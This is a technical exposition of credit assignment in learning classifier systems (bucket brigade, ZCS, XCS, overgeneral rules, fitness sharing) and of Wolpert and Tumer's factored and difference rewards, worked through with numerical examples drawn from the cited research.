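Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, suggested keeping bucket-brigade chains short by organizing the program's behavior into modules, so that a long sequence of actions consists of short chains at several levels. In a single chain of sixteen actions, credit takes around sixteen repetitions to reach the first action. If the actions form four modules of four, credit only has to travel four steps within a module and four between modules. The program then needs some sign that a module has done its part. If it rewards the module's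 rules on that sign alone, they can earn credit even when the rest of the plan fails, which is reward misspecification on a smaller scale.

*Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems* describes a "locality/globality dilemma" in assigning credit: the bucket brigade needs less memory and less peak computation, but profit sharing, which assigns credit over a longer range, typically performs clearly better. The paper offers a hierarchical algorithm as a compromise.

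### General rules and their exceptions

A default hierarchy consists of a general rule and more specific rules that override it. In Lane's example, a pedestrian's general rule is to get out of the way of any large approaching vehicle. An exception is to stay put if the vehicle is a bus and the pedestrian is waiting at a bus stop. A further exception applies if the bus fails to slow down. A few such rules can replace a long list of separate cases.

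Holland expected the bucket brigade to produce default hierarchies automatically. An exception rule is more specific than the default rule, so it bids higher and usually wins in the situations it covers. When it wins, the default doesn't act or pay its bid. The default therefore avoids a loss, and both rules can remain strong.

This works only while the exception keeps outbidding the default, and the payments tend to eliminate its lead. For example, suppose there are four equally common situations. The default applies to all four and is right in three, while the exception applies only to the fourth and is right there. A correct action earns 100 points and a wrong one earns 0. The exception bids 15 percent of its strength because it tests three digits of the input, and the default bids 5 percent because it tests one.

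At equal strengths the exception bids three times as much as the default. If the program picks the winner with probability proportional to its bid, the exception acts three times out of four in the fourth situation. But each rule's strength changes until its bid matches its average income. The exception earns 100 whenever it acts, so its bid settles at 100, with a strength of 667, while the default's bid settles at about 87, with a strength of 1,732. The default then acts in 46 percent of the cases where it is wrong. The program averages 88 points, compared with 75 if it had no exception rule and 100 if the exception always acted in the fourth situation.

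Always choosing the highest bidder would help, but the two bids become so close that a little noise in the rewards can reverse their order. Breeding makes the problem worse because, with these strengths, the genetic algorithm favors the default over the exception by 2.6 to one.

Most of the trouble disappears if specificity affects which rule wins but not how much strength the winner gives up. Suppose the winner gives up 10 percent of its strength, whichever rule it is, and the program multiplies the exception's chances of winning by three. The exception's strength then settles at 1,000 and the default's at 927. The default now acts in 24 percent of the cases where it is wrong, the program averages 94 points, and the genetic algorithm treats the two rules almost equally.

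Experimental results agree on payment but conflict on the value of bidding. Wilson's advice to leave specificity out of the deductions fits the arithmetic. But he also found that the bid competition did not encourage default hierarchies at all, although they would form under a somewhat different algorithm. Riolo, by contrast, found that bidding had to favor more specific rules if default hierarchies were to last. He also found that the program must not delete strong rules at random, which is a problem with breeding rather than payment. Wilson's system was simplified, so the two results may not directly contradict each other. Robert Smith and Goldberg also worked on bidding for default hierarchies.

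Lane describes another experiment of Riolo's from 1989 as one of the few that showed default hierarchies emerging. The program had to sort eight-digit binary inputs into four categories and received a reward for each correct answer. It started with 100 random rules, too few to have a separate rule for each of the 256 inputs, so it had to generalize. After 30,000 trials it was right more than half the time. Riolo examined the strong rules and found general rules working together with exceptions, some in ways that are hard to put into English.

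So default hierarchies can form, though the program was still far from solving the task. If the four categories are equally common, guessing is right a quarter of the time. A well-chosen set of 17 rules would have been right every time, and the program had room for nearly six times as many.

Holland cites Goldberg's 1983 work on gas pipelines as a concrete example of default hierarchies. Bull reports in *Learning Classifier Systems* that Goldberg's program used 60 rules to detect leaks and set the inflow, and that it became an effective controller after about 1,000 simulated days.

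### Rules that work together and compete to breed

Wilson and Goldberg's 1989 paper, *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems*, reviews these difficulties, including a conflict built into the Michigan approach. Rules have to cooperate when the program acts but compete when the genetic algorithm breeds new ones. Bull explains that the algorithm has to build a set of different rules that solve the task together, rather than find a single best solution as in ordinary optimization. Choosing parents only by strength from the whole population does nothing to preserve that set.

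Choosing parents in proportion to strength can eliminate rules the system needs, even when every strength is accurate. Suppose a task has two equally common situations, X and Y, that require different rules. The rule for X earns 100 points when it acts, and the rule for Y earns 50. The program starts with 50 copies of each and replaces the whole population every generation, choosing parents in proportion to strength. The expected ratio of X rules to Y rules doubles each generation, so the split is 67 to 33 after one generation and 97 to 3 after five. After seven, the expected number of copies of the rule for Y is below one. Once none are left, the program has dozens of identical rules for X and earns 100 points from one visit to each situation, down from 150.

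Breeding causes this failure, since with a fixed population both rules would stay and the program would keep earning 150. The failure doesn't involve free riding, because the rule for X earned its strength through its own contribution.

Dividing the reward among the copies prevents the takeover. If all copies of the rule for X share its 100 points, each additional copy reduces the others' share. The population stops changing at 67 copies for X and 33 for Y, where every copy receives about 1.5 points. The rule for Y now survives even though its copies receive less in total. Equal division stops duplicates from crowding out other useful rules, but it also rewards any rule in the group that did nothing to help, which is how the lamp rule got its unearned reward.

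Wilson's ZCS divides the payment only among the rules that proposed the chosen action. In the finger-and-lamp example, a rule that proposed switching on the lamp would get no share of the payment for closing a finger and would pay a tax instead. As Bull describes it, ZCS also has no internal message list, so a rule cannot collect payments for sending messages. However, ZCS gives up Holland's scheme of many rules acting in parallel.

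ZCS still draws parents from the entire population, but a parent gives half its strength to its offspring, so copying a rule doesn't create new strength. In early tests, ZCS performed well but not optimally. In later tests, it performed optimally on several well-known problems, though the results seemed particularly sensitive to some settings.

XCS, Wilson's next design, also changes which rules compete to breed. It chooses both parents from rules that fit the same situation and propose the same action. A rule for X therefore competes for reproduction with other rules for X, and its higher reward gives it no advantage over a rule for Y. XCS still deletes rules from the whole population, but it takes into account the estimated size of the groups each rule belongs to, so that it keeps some rules for every part of the task.

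## Why can rules that are often wrong displace rules that are right?

In many tasks, a rule that is wrong in some states scores higher than the rules that are right in those states. The program then picks the wrong action, breeds new rules from the one that proposed it, and may delete the rule that was right.

### A rule that is right half the time

Suppose a task has two equally common states and two possible actions, with these rewards:

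| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 200 |

A program that picks A in state 1 and B in state 2 averages 600 points, the best possible result. Suppose each rule's strength equals the average reward it receives. The rule "state 2 → B" is never wrong and has a strength of 200. The rule "either state → A" is always wrong in state 2 but has a strength of 500. A program that always follows the strongest matching rule therefore chooses A in state 2, earns nothing there, and averages 500 points.

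Drawing rules at random in proportion to their strength helps only a little. The overgeneral rule then acts less often in state 2 than in state 1, so fewer of its rewards are zero, and its strength rises to 574. The program still follows it on 74 percent of visits to state 2 and averages 526 points. The genetic algorithm selects it almost three times as often as "state 2 → B".

The problem vanishes if B also pays 1,000 in state 2. "State 2 → B" then has a strength of 1,000, and the overgeneral rule averages 500 if it acts equally often in both states. More generally, let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards for the right action in the two states, let wrong actions pay nothing, and let f be the fraction of the overgeneral rule's actions that fall in state 1. The overgeneral rule is stronger than the right rule in state 2 if

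f × R₁ > R₂

With f at one half, this requires R₁ to be more than twice R₂. If the rule acts in state 1 nine times out of ten, R₂ only has to be below 900 when R₁ is 1,000. But if R₁ and R₂ are equal, the condition cannot hold, because f is less than 1. Likewise, with any number of states, if every right action gets the same reward and every wrong action gets less, a rule that is sometimes wrong averages less than a rule that is always right.

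### Rewards that differ in size

Tim Kovacs called these rules strong overgenerals. A strong overgeneral is wrong in some state but stronger than a correct rule it competes with there. *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (Kovacs, Martin and Spears, 2001) sets out the minimal conditions for such rules and shows that they depend on the reward function. The example above is about as simple as possible, since there must be at least two states for a rule to generalize over and at least two actions for it to choose the wrong one.

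In this example, the reward function also has to be biased, meaning that right actions earn different amounts in different states. But bias alone is not enough. If B earned 600 in state 2, the overgeneral rule would still be wrong half the time, but its average of 500 would not make it strong.

*Strength or Accuracy?* (Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues, 2000) considers some of the good reasons a designer can have for giving unequal rewards. For instance, a program that controls a pipeline might receive 1,000 points for catching a leak and 200 for a correct routine adjustment, because leaks matter more. These rewards accurately reflect the designer's priorities, so they are not misspecified. The local and global goals diverge when the program averages the rewards within a single rule. The designer could avoid this by giving 1,000 points for both actions, but then the program could not learn which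 mistakes are more serious.

Subtracting the average reward of each state, which fixed the earlier example of rules M and N, doesn't work here. If A and B are equally likely, the average rewards are 500 in state 1 and 100 in state 2. The overgeneral rule then gains 500 in state 1 and loses 100 in state 2, for an average of 200, while "State 2 → B" gains only 100. The overgeneral rule keeps its advantage because it is right in state 1, where the choice of action affects the reward more than in state 2, whereas M got its high score from a state in which the choice made no difference.

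### Why tasks of several steps are biased from the start

A program can receive unequal payoffs even if the environment offers a single reward of fixed size. Kovacs and colleagues show in *Strength or Accuracy?* that any nontrivial multi-step task has a biased Q-function, which gives the expected discounted reward for each action in each state.

Discounting can give a rule that is often wrong a higher average value than a rule that is always right. Suppose food is worth 1,000 points and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.71, the discount Wilson used. The right move is then worth 1,000 points one step from the food and 710 points two steps away. A rule that makes the right move next to the food but walks into a tree two steps away earns 1,000 points in the first place and 504 in the second, because hitting the tree wastes one step before the right move can be made (0.71 × 710 = 504).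 If the rule acts equally often in both places, it averages 752 points, while a rule that acts only two steps away and always makes the right move there averages 710.

The overgeneral rule earns more on average than the right rule for any discount factor γ below 1. Measured in units of the final reward, the overgeneral rule averages (1 + γ²)/2 and the right rule earns γ. The difference is (1 − γ)²/2, which shrinks as γ approaches 1 but stays positive. The two situations must look similar enough for one condition to match both, which is common when a program senses only its immediate surroundings.

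### ZCS in a long corridor

Wilson kept ZCS minimal so that researchers could see what each part of a classifier system does. For each action, the program adds up the strengths of the matching rules that propose it, then picks an action at random with probability proportional to its total. If no rule matches, or the matching rules are very weak, it performs "covering" by writing a new rule from the current input, replacing some digits with #, and attaching a random action.

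Cliff and Ross (1995) published the first independent reconstruction of ZCS in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*. They reproduced Wilson's results, in which a simulated animal learned near-optimal routes to food on small grids. They also gave the program one or two digits of memory so it could tell apart places that looked identical. This worked, but occasionally a program that had learned the task well suddenly became almost as bad as an untrained one.

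Cliff and Ross first wondered whether chance caused the problem. If a weak action happens to succeed several times in a row, the program may start to prefer it over a better one. To rule this out, they built a winding corridor with food at one end. Every cell looked different, and only one of the eight possible moves led closer to the food, so a poor move could never succeed by luck. They also removed the program's memory. To their surprise, ZCS could not reliably learn the full 18-cell corridor.

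They then shortened the corridor to find the length at which the problems began. With six cells, learning went smoothly. With nine, performance dipped from time to time, and with ten, it once fell close to the level of an untrained program. Above eleven cells, the worst stretches were worse than random movement. In one run with 13 cells, the program got near the optimum but then did worse than random for about 500 trials in a row. With 14 cells, the average over ten runs was almost never near the optimum of 7.5 steps.

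Part of the cause was what Cliff and Ross call greedy classifier creation. An animal that starts in a random cell of a 14-cell corridor and goes straight to the food passes through the cell next to the food in every trial, but visits the far end in only one trial out of 14. Discounting also reduces the reward for a move from the far end to about an eighty-fifth of the reward for the last move. Rules for cells near the food therefore become stronger and have more offspring, which replace rules for distant cells.

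If the program loses its last rule for a distant cell, covering replaces it with a rule with a random action, which is wrong seven times out of eight. This can ruin a trial, but the animal cannot reach the food until covering has produced a right move, so the next trial should go well. Greedy creation alone therefore doesn't easily explain why a collapse lasted for hundreds of trials.

Cliff and Ross found that the stronger cause was rules that gain strength near the food but also match distant cells, where their moves are wrong. During a collapse, the rules that proposed wrong moves in the distant cells were stronger than any rule that covering would have produced, and they also matched cells near the food. For example, the right move is south in the second cell from the food and north in the seventh. The inputs for the two cells differ in only 4 of 16 digits, so a condition with # in those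 four places matches both. A rule with this condition that moves south gains strength in the second cell but sends the animal the wrong way in the seventh.

Such a rule can take many steps to weaken. Suppose the strongest rule in a cell has a strength of 750 and keeps moving the learner into a tree. With Wilson's settings, the rule gives up a fifth of its strength at each step and gets back 71 percent of that, so it loses 5.8 percent per step. It needs 13 steps to fall below 358, the value of the right move four steps from the food, and about 70 steps to fall below 12, the value 14 steps away.

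To test the diagnosis directly, Cliff and Ross trained ZCS for 5,000 trials on a four-cell corridor and then looked at which moves its rules favored in the 18-cell version. Training had not included 14 of those cells, but the rules strongly favored wrong moves in eight of them. In the most distant cell, the favored move happened to be right. Adding memory made the collapses worse, and similar instability appeared in a simulation with continuous space. Cliff and Ross concluded that ZCS could not penalize inaccurate rules, and they expected Wilson's next system, XCS, to do better.

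### Scoring rules by accuracy

XCS, published in 1995, uses a rule's prediction to choose actions and its fitness to choose parents for the genetic algorithm, instead of using strength for both. The prediction estimates how much reward the rule's action leads to, and the fitness depends on how accurate that prediction is. A rule that always leads to 200 points can therefore be just as fit as one that always leads to 1,000.

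After each action, the program updates every matching rule that proposed it. These rules form the action set. P stands for the payment they receive, which is the reward and, in tasks of several steps, also the discounted highest prediction for the next state. In a widely used form, the updates are:

- Error: ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)
- Prediction: p ← p + β(P − p)
- Accuracy: κ = 1 if ε < ε₀, otherwise κ = α(ε/ε₀)^(−ν)
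- Relative accuracy: κ′ = κ divided by the sum of κ over the action set, counting every copy of a rule
- Fitness: F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

The learning rate β is usually 0.2. The tolerance ε₀ is usually 10 points when rewards go up to 1,000, and errors below it count as zero. Above the tolerance, accuracy falls steeply, with α commonly set to 0.1 and ν to 5. In *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown trace three successive versions of Wilson's formula for accuracy. UCS, a related system for tasks in which the right answers are known during training, bases a rule's fitness on its accuracy raised to a power. With an exponent of 10, a rule that is right half the time gets a value of about 0.001.

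In the two-state example, the overgeneral rule "either state → A" receives 1,000 and 0 equally often. Its error then averages exactly 500, whatever its current prediction. If the prediction is 700, for instance, it misses by 300 half the time and by 700 the other half. Once the numbers settle, the rules look like this:

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → A | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
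| State 1 → B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State 2 → A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State 2 → B | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Either state → A | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |
| Either state → B | 100 | 100 | 0.000001 |

To choose an action, XCS averages the predictions of the rules that propose each one, weighting each rule by its fitness. In state 2, "either state → A" predicts 500 but has almost no weight compared with "state 2 → A", which predicts 0. The average for A is therefore close to 0, while the average for B is 200, so XCS correctly chooses B.

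The rule "state 2 → A" always proposes the wrong action, but XCS needs it because otherwise only the overgeneral rule would propose A in state 2. With no competitor in the action set, the overgeneral rule would have a relative accuracy of 1, so XCS would forecast 500 points for A and choose it over B. XCS is therefore designed to learn the consequences of every action in every state, including the bad ones. It also breeds rules within action sets, so an accurate rule such as "state 2 → A" soon has far more offspring than its overgeneral competitor.

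The system needs some time to identify a rule as accurate. If "state 2 → B" starts with its prediction and error both at 0, its first reward of 200 raises the error to 40. The error peaks at 82 and drops below the tolerance only after 21 updates. Wilson shortened this period by using plain averages for a rule's first few updates.

XCS also changes what counts as too general. Suppose an action is the best choice in two states, but the reward is 1,000 in one and 200 in the other. A strength-based system can use one rule for both states, and that rule is always right. In XCS the same rule has an error of 400, so the program splits it into two. Kovacs and colleagues therefore define overgenerality differently for the two kinds of system in both their 2000 and 2001 papers.

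### What the multiplexer results prove

Researchers have most often tested XCS on the multiplexer. In the six-digit version, the first two digits form an address that points to one of the other four, and the program has to give the value of that digit. In 101101, for instance, the address is 10, which is binary for 2. Because counting starts at zero, this points to the third of the last four digits, so the answer is 0. Guessing is right half the time. XCS reaches 100 percent with a population of 400 rules.

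Kovacs and Kerber (2004), in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, ran XCS on this task with the genetic algorithm turned off. The program generated 400 random rules at the start and then only updated their predictions and fitness. Averaged over 100 runs, it also reached 100 percent, and sooner than the normal XCS. On the eleven-digit multiplexer, 800 random rules reached about 86 percent and 3,200 reached about 98 percent, while the normal XCS eventually reached 100 percent with 800 rules.

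These experiments show what accuracy scoring can achieve on its own. Many of the random rules were overgeneral, but these had little weight in the vote, so the few accurate rules decided the answer. Kovacs and Kerber did not propose this as a practical method, because the number of random rules it needs grows quickly with the size of the task.

The multiplexer is a much less useful test for strong overgenerals. In Kovacs and Kerber's version, every right answer earns 1,000 points and every wrong one earns 0. With equal rewards for right answers, a rule that is sometimes wrong cannot average more than one that is always right. A perfect score on this task is therefore weak evidence that XCS has solved the problem that ZCS could not. Mazes are a better test because discounting makes their payoffs unequal.

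### Dividing the reward among copies

ZCS already contains another possible defense, called fitness sharing, though its early critics gave it little attention. ZCS divides each reward equally among the rules in the action set, which can make overgeneral rules lose their advantage.

As with the earlier rules for situations X and Y, the number of copies of each rule adjusts until every copy earns about the same. In the two-state example, the population might settle at 100 copies of "state 1 → A" and 20 of "state 2 → B", and each copy receives 10 points when it acts. If breeding adds one copy of "either state → A", the new copy also receives about 10 points in state 1, but nothing in state 2. It averages 5 points, half what the other rules get, so it is likely to disappear.

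In *ZCS Redux* (2002), Bull and Hurst used equations to model competition between rules in a task with two inputs. On input 0, the reward was 3,000 for action 0 and 1,000 for action 1. On input 1, it was 8 for action 0 and 1,000 for action 1. A general rule that chose action 0 on both inputs would average 1,504, more than the 1,000 earned by the correct rule for input 1. Without sharing, the population converged on copies of the rule with the highest reward, which chose action 0 on input 0. With sharing, the overgeneral rule disappeared, and the population kept rules for both inputs.

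Raising the payment of 8 to 800 weakened the defense. In the simplest model, the overgeneral rule then occupied more of the population than any right rule for input 1. Sharing depends on how much a rule earns, whether or not a better action is available. If A paid 160 in state 2 of the earlier example, a single copy proposing A there would receive the full 160. Copies proposing A would then accumulate until there were four for every five proposing B.

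A fuller model included ZCS's gradual updates and its tax on rules whose action the program did not choose. Rules in this model earned nothing when they did not act. With a learning rate of 0.2, the model found the right rules even when 398 of the 400 initial rules were general. With a learning rate of 0.8, the overgeneral rule kept a larger share than any right rule for input 1. On a two-step task, the model found an optimal solution at either rate, but the higher rate produced less varied behavior. A setting that helps on one task may therefore hurt performance on another.

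Bull and Hurst then ran the mazes again with new settings. The table gives the average number of steps to the food, first during learning and then in a final test. In the test, breeding was turned off and the program always chose the strongest action. Woods101 contains two places that look the same but require different moves, so the program had one digit of memory in that maze.

| Maze | Best possible | Wilson's settings | New settings, while learning | New settings, final test |
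|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods1 | 1.7 | about 3 while learning, 2.3 in the final test | about 1.9 | optimal |
| Woods14 (the 18-cell corridor) | 9.5 | unreliable | about 20 | optimal |
| Woods101 | 2.9 | 3.5 in the final test | close to optimal | near-optimal |

In Woods1, the new settings included a discount factor of 0.02, so a move two steps from the food was worth only 20 points, while the last move was worth 1,000. This bias is far greater than with Wilson's setting, and according to Kovacs's account, it should make strong overgenerals more likely. The improvement is therefore good evidence that sharing can counteract a biased reward.

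For the corridor, Bull and Hurst kept Wilson's discount, raised the learning rate to 0.8 and doubled the population to 800. They also tried starting with many more # symbols, which should have produced more overgeneral rules, but performance barely changed. They concluded that ZCS had failed because unsuitable settings disrupted fitness sharing, not because of overgeneral rules themselves.

That conclusion seems somewhat too strong. Cliff and Ross had found overgeneral rules at work during the collapses, and a disrupted sharing process would let such rules persist. Doubling the population also directly reduces the loss of rules for distant cells, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. While it was still learning, the program took about twice as many steps as necessary.

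The final rules in the corridor were about equally fit at every distance from the food, as the theory predicts, but distant cells had fewer of them. If the number of rules were strictly proportional to the discounted reward, the farthest cell would have less than one rule out of 800. Distant cells can therefore lose their rules to chance deletions even when the fitness values are right. Bull and Hurst left open how hard it is to find good settings for a new problem.

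Wilson also objected that sharing makes a rule's fitness hard to interpret, because fitness no longer measures how much reward the action brings. Bull and Hurst's answer was to store the total reward separately for anyone who wants to inspect it, though the program itself doesn't need it.

### Overgeneral rules that look accurate

Accuracy scoring can also favor overgeneral rules over correct ones. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (Kovacs, 2004) defines a fit overgeneral as an overgeneral rule with higher fitness than a correct competitor. Strong overgenerals are fit in a strength-based system, where strength serves as fitness, but not in XCS, which bases fitness on accuracy. However, Kovacs showed how to construct overgeneral rules that are fit in XCS but not in the strength-based version, by making rewards more variable in some states than in others.

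In a hypothetical example, two states, X and Y, are equally common. Action B always earns a reward of 450. Action A earns 300 in Y, while in X it earns either 0 or 1,000 at random, for an average of 500. The right choices are A in X and B in Y.

The correct rule "X → A" predicts 500 points, and every reward differs from that prediction by 500. The overgeneral rule "either state → A" predicts 400. Its average error is 500 in X but only 100 in Y, or 300 overall. With the usual exponent of 5, XCS rates the overgeneral rule as 13 times as accurate as the correct one. The forecast for A in X then falls to between 400 and 415 points, below the 450 for B, so XCS chooses B and gets an average of 50 fewer points per visit than A would give.

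A strength-based program would rank these rules correctly, since "X → A" has a strength of 500 and the overgeneral rule only 400. More training doesn't solve the problem for XCS, because the correct rule's error comes from randomness in the rewards. XCS uses the same error measure for unpredictable rewards and for a badly chosen condition, and in this case the worse rule has the lower error.

XCS also struggled with long corridors, contrary to Cliff and Ross's expectation. As Bull and Hurst report, Pier Luca Lanzi found in 1997 that XCS took around 250 steps to reach the food in Woods14, even after he had changed several settings in its favor. Lanzi suggested that the program visited some cells too rarely for its generalization to work properly. He obtained optimal performance by adding an operator that replaced # symbols in inaccurate rules with specific digits. This made XCS more like ordinary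 Q-learning with a separate entry for each state, and reduced the generalization that rules are meant to provide. Wilson later reached optimal performance with a different set of changes.

In 2001, Alwyn Barry found that discounting makes payments many steps from the reward so small that XCS can hardly distinguish accurate rules from inaccurate ones. With a discount factor of 0.71 and a final reward of 1,000, the right move is worth 33 points at 11 steps from the food and a wasted step is worth 23, a difference smaller than the usual error tolerance of 10. A rule that is right in one such cell and wrong in another can therefore count as perfectly accurate. A smaller tolerance would catch such rules, but it would also make XCS treat more of the ordinary noise in rewards as inaccuracy.

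ZCS and XCS also respond differently when the task changes. Bull and Hurst switched the rewards in their model of ZCS partway through. When the rules for the new task were already common, the model adapted in about 500 generations. When the new best action had previously earned only 8 points, it took about 5,000, because the model had kept hardly any rules for that action. XCS would have kept an accurate rule for that action and only had to update the rule's prediction. But in the first case, XCS would have had to break up a general rule whose two rewards were no longer equal, so Bull and Hurst expected it to have no significant advantage.

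## Is there a test of whether local rewards fit the system's goal?

Researchers found most of the faults in classifier systems by running the programs and then inspecting the rules, but it would be easier to check a reward scheme before running it. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA developed such a check for any system whose parts each learn from their own rewards. In *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (1999), they assume that the parts are good at raising their own rewards, and ask which rewards would then also produce a high reward for the whole system.

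*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* uses rush-hour traffic to show that parts pursuing their own rewards can lower the system-level reward, even when it is the sum of those rewards. Suppose each driver's reward is a quick trip, and the system-level reward is the sum of the drivers' rewards. Traffic would flow better if all the drivers held back as though there were metering lights at the on-ramps. But any one driver gets home sooner by not holding back, so nobody does, and the total reward is lower than if everyone had.

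### Factoredness

Wolpert and Tumer's test changes one part's action at a time and keeps the other parts' actions fixed. A reward scheme is factored if a change in one part's action raises that part's own reward exactly when it raises the system-level reward. Let G be the system-level reward, g the part's own reward, a and b two actions open to the part, and z everything the other parts do. The scheme is factored if

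sign of [g(a, z) − g(b, z)] = sign of [G(a, z) − G(b, z)]

for every part, every pair of actions and every z.

The cup-lifting robot arm has two finger rules and a lamp rule. If the program divides the 100 points for a lift equally among the active rules, the lamp rule gets 33.3 points if it acts and nothing if it doesn't, while G is 100 either way. The left side of the equation is positive and the right side is zero, so equal division fails the test. We can work this out with one line of arithmetic, without simulating breeding.

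Giving every part the whole system's reward, G, passes the test trivially, because each part's own reward, g, then equals G. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* proves that a reward is factored exactly when it increases with G while the other parts' actions are held fixed. The designer can therefore add to or subtract from a part's reward any amount that the part cannot influence, and the reward will still pass the test.

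The difference reward makes use of this freedom. It is the system-level reward minus what it would have been without the part in question:

D(a, z) = G(a, z) − G(c, z)

where c is a fixed default, such as doing nothing. If the part switches from b to a, the second term stays the same and cancels out:

D(a, z) − D(b, z) = G(a, z) − G(b, z)

The part's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the system's. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

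A factored scheme guarantees only that when a change to one part raises that part's reward, it also serves the system's goal. If both of the robot's fingers are open, closing just one lifts nothing, so neither finger's rule gets a reward for closing first. The system can get stuck where changing any single part brings no improvement, even though changing two together could.

### Learnability

A reward can be factored and still be hard to learn from. Suppose 100 parts each add either 0 or 1 to G, and 99 of them choose at random. If every part receives G as its reward, the remaining part's choice changes its reward by 1, while the other parts' choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 5. The part would need roughly 200 trials of each action to tell reliably which is better. With a difference reward and a default action of 0, the other parts' contributions cancel, and one trial of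 each action is enough.

Wolpert and Tumer call this property learnability. It is the typical change in a part's reward when its own action varies, divided by the typical change when the other parts' actions vary. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains why the difference reward usually has higher learnability than the team reward. The term subtracted in the difference reward doesn't depend on the part's own action, so the numerator is the same for both rewards. The denominator is usually much smaller for the difference reward, because most of the effect of the other parts' actions appears in both of its terms and cancels.

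The noise doesn't always cancel completely. The left finger's difference reward is 100 if the right finger closes and 0 if it doesn't, so it still depends on the other rule. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a factored system generally can't have rewards that depend only on each part's own action. For example, if two parts each choose a number and G is the product, raising one number increases G when the other is positive and decreases it when the other is negative, so no reward based on one number alone could be right in both cases.

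The designer can also replace the fixed default with an average over the part's possible actions, which tends to reduce the noise further. The earlier correction for rules M and N worked this way, subtracting the average payoff of the situation in which a rule acted.

### Four ways to pay for one lift

The table shows what each rule receives for one lift under four schemes.

| Scheme | Left finger | Right finger | Lamp | Total paid |
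|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares among active rules | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Full team reward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Difference reward | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

When the reward is split equally, all three rules learn that acting increases their reward. This is correct for the fingers but wrong for the lamp. The free rider in the classifier system prospered in the same way.

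The effect of the full team reward depends on how the program learns. If a learner controls the lamp and compares its reward with the lamp on and off, it gets 100 both times and learns that the lamp makes no difference. A classifier system compares the strengths of different rules, so the lamp rule would still become as strong as the finger rules. Factoredness is therefore not enough for a program that ranks its parts against each other. The difference reward works for both kinds of program in this example because it gives the lamp rule 0 and each finger rule 100.

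The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each part the average amount by which the reward rises when that part joins, over all the orders in which the parts could join one at a time. The lift becomes possible when the second finger rule joins. Each finger rule joins after the other in three of the six orders, so each gets 50. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive: equal contributors get equal credit, irrelevant ones get nothing, and the credits sum to the total.

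Difference rewards need not sum to the reward received. Here they sum to 200 because the lift needs both fingers, so removing either one would lose the full 100. Difference rewards can also give a rule too little credit. If the program holds two identical left-finger rules that act together, it can remove either without losing the lift, so both get 0. A program that deleted every rule with a score of 0 would then lose the left finger, unless it deleted one rule at a time and recalculated after each deletion. The Shapley value gives the two copies 16.7 each and the right finger 66.7.

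But the Shapley value can fail the factoredness test, so a fair way to divide credit afterward can be a poor incentive beforehand. Suppose program A can write either a short note or a full answer. The note is worth nothing by itself but lets program B produce an answer worth 100 points. The full answer is worth 80 by itself, but B then edits it into one worth 60. B earns nothing alone. A's Shapley value is the average of what it earns alone and what it adds to B, which is (0 + 100)/2 = 50 for the note and (80 + 60)/2 = 70 for the full answer. A learner with this reward would choose the full answer and lower the system's score by 40 points. The difference reward is 100 for the note and 60 for the full answer, so a learner with that reward would choose the note.

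### A bar with too many customers

Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 simulated agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x × e^(−x/6), multiplied by a weight for that night, so its value peaks at six visitors and then falls as the bar gets more crowded. Each agent keeps an estimate of its reward for each night and mostly picks nights with high estimates, experimenting less over time.

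In one version, only a single night counts, with a weight of 7. The total is highest, at 15.5, when six agents come that night and the other 162 choose nights worth nothing. If visitors split the night's value equally, a seventh visitor receives 2.2 points, even though the visit lowers the total by 0.19. Every agent does better by coming, but if all 168 come, the night is worth almost nothing. The difference reward gives the seventh visitor −0.19 instead.

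The results matched the theory. With equal division, the total was very poor and got worse as the agents learned. With the team reward, the agents reached the best outcome after 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as with the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, the team reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. These figures are averages over 50 runs. The difference reward's advantage also grew with the number of agents, as expected if the problem with the team reward is noise.

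The difference reward also required less information, since an agent only needed to know the attendance on its own night, while the team reward required the attendance on all seven. But the bar problem suits the method well, because the formula for G is known and recalculating it without one visitor is easy.

In another experiment, Wolpert and Tumer used a difference reward to route packets through a computer network. Routers usually send each packet along the path that appears quickest, ignoring the congestion this causes for others. Wolpert and Tumer compared their routers with an idealized version of this method in which every router always knew the quickest path. Their routers had imperfect information but still achieved significantly higher total throughput. The routers also avoided Braess's paradox, in which adding a link to a network slows everyone's traffic.

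### Removing the wrong thing

The proof that difference rewards are factored assumes that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the part's action. This assumption fails if the action affects other parts and the calculation leaves those effects in place. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* therefore requires the designer to reset both the action and everything it affects.

In a second version of the bar problem, each leader has two followers, who always attend on the same night as the leader. Suppose there are two nights, 0 and 1, and the system earns 1 point when a group attends on night 1 and nothing when it attends on night 0. The leader's reward is the system's score, G, minus the value of G with the leader reset to night 0 and the followers left where they were. When the group attends on night 1, this calculation splits it up. That can never actually happen, but the formula for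 G still assigns the combination a value, say 2 points. The leader's reward is then 1 − 2 = −1 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, so the leader learns to choose night 0, even though the system earns more on night 1.

Wolpert and Tumer chose values that made this error as damaging as possible. When the calculation left out the followers, performance started low and declined. At week 500, they had the program use past attendance to find the two agents whose choices were most closely correlated with each agent's and include them in that agent's calculation. The system then quickly reached the best possible result. With randomly chosen values, performance dipped for a while after this change and then also reached the optimum. The correction worked partly because each leader had exactly two followers, and the program was set to look for two.

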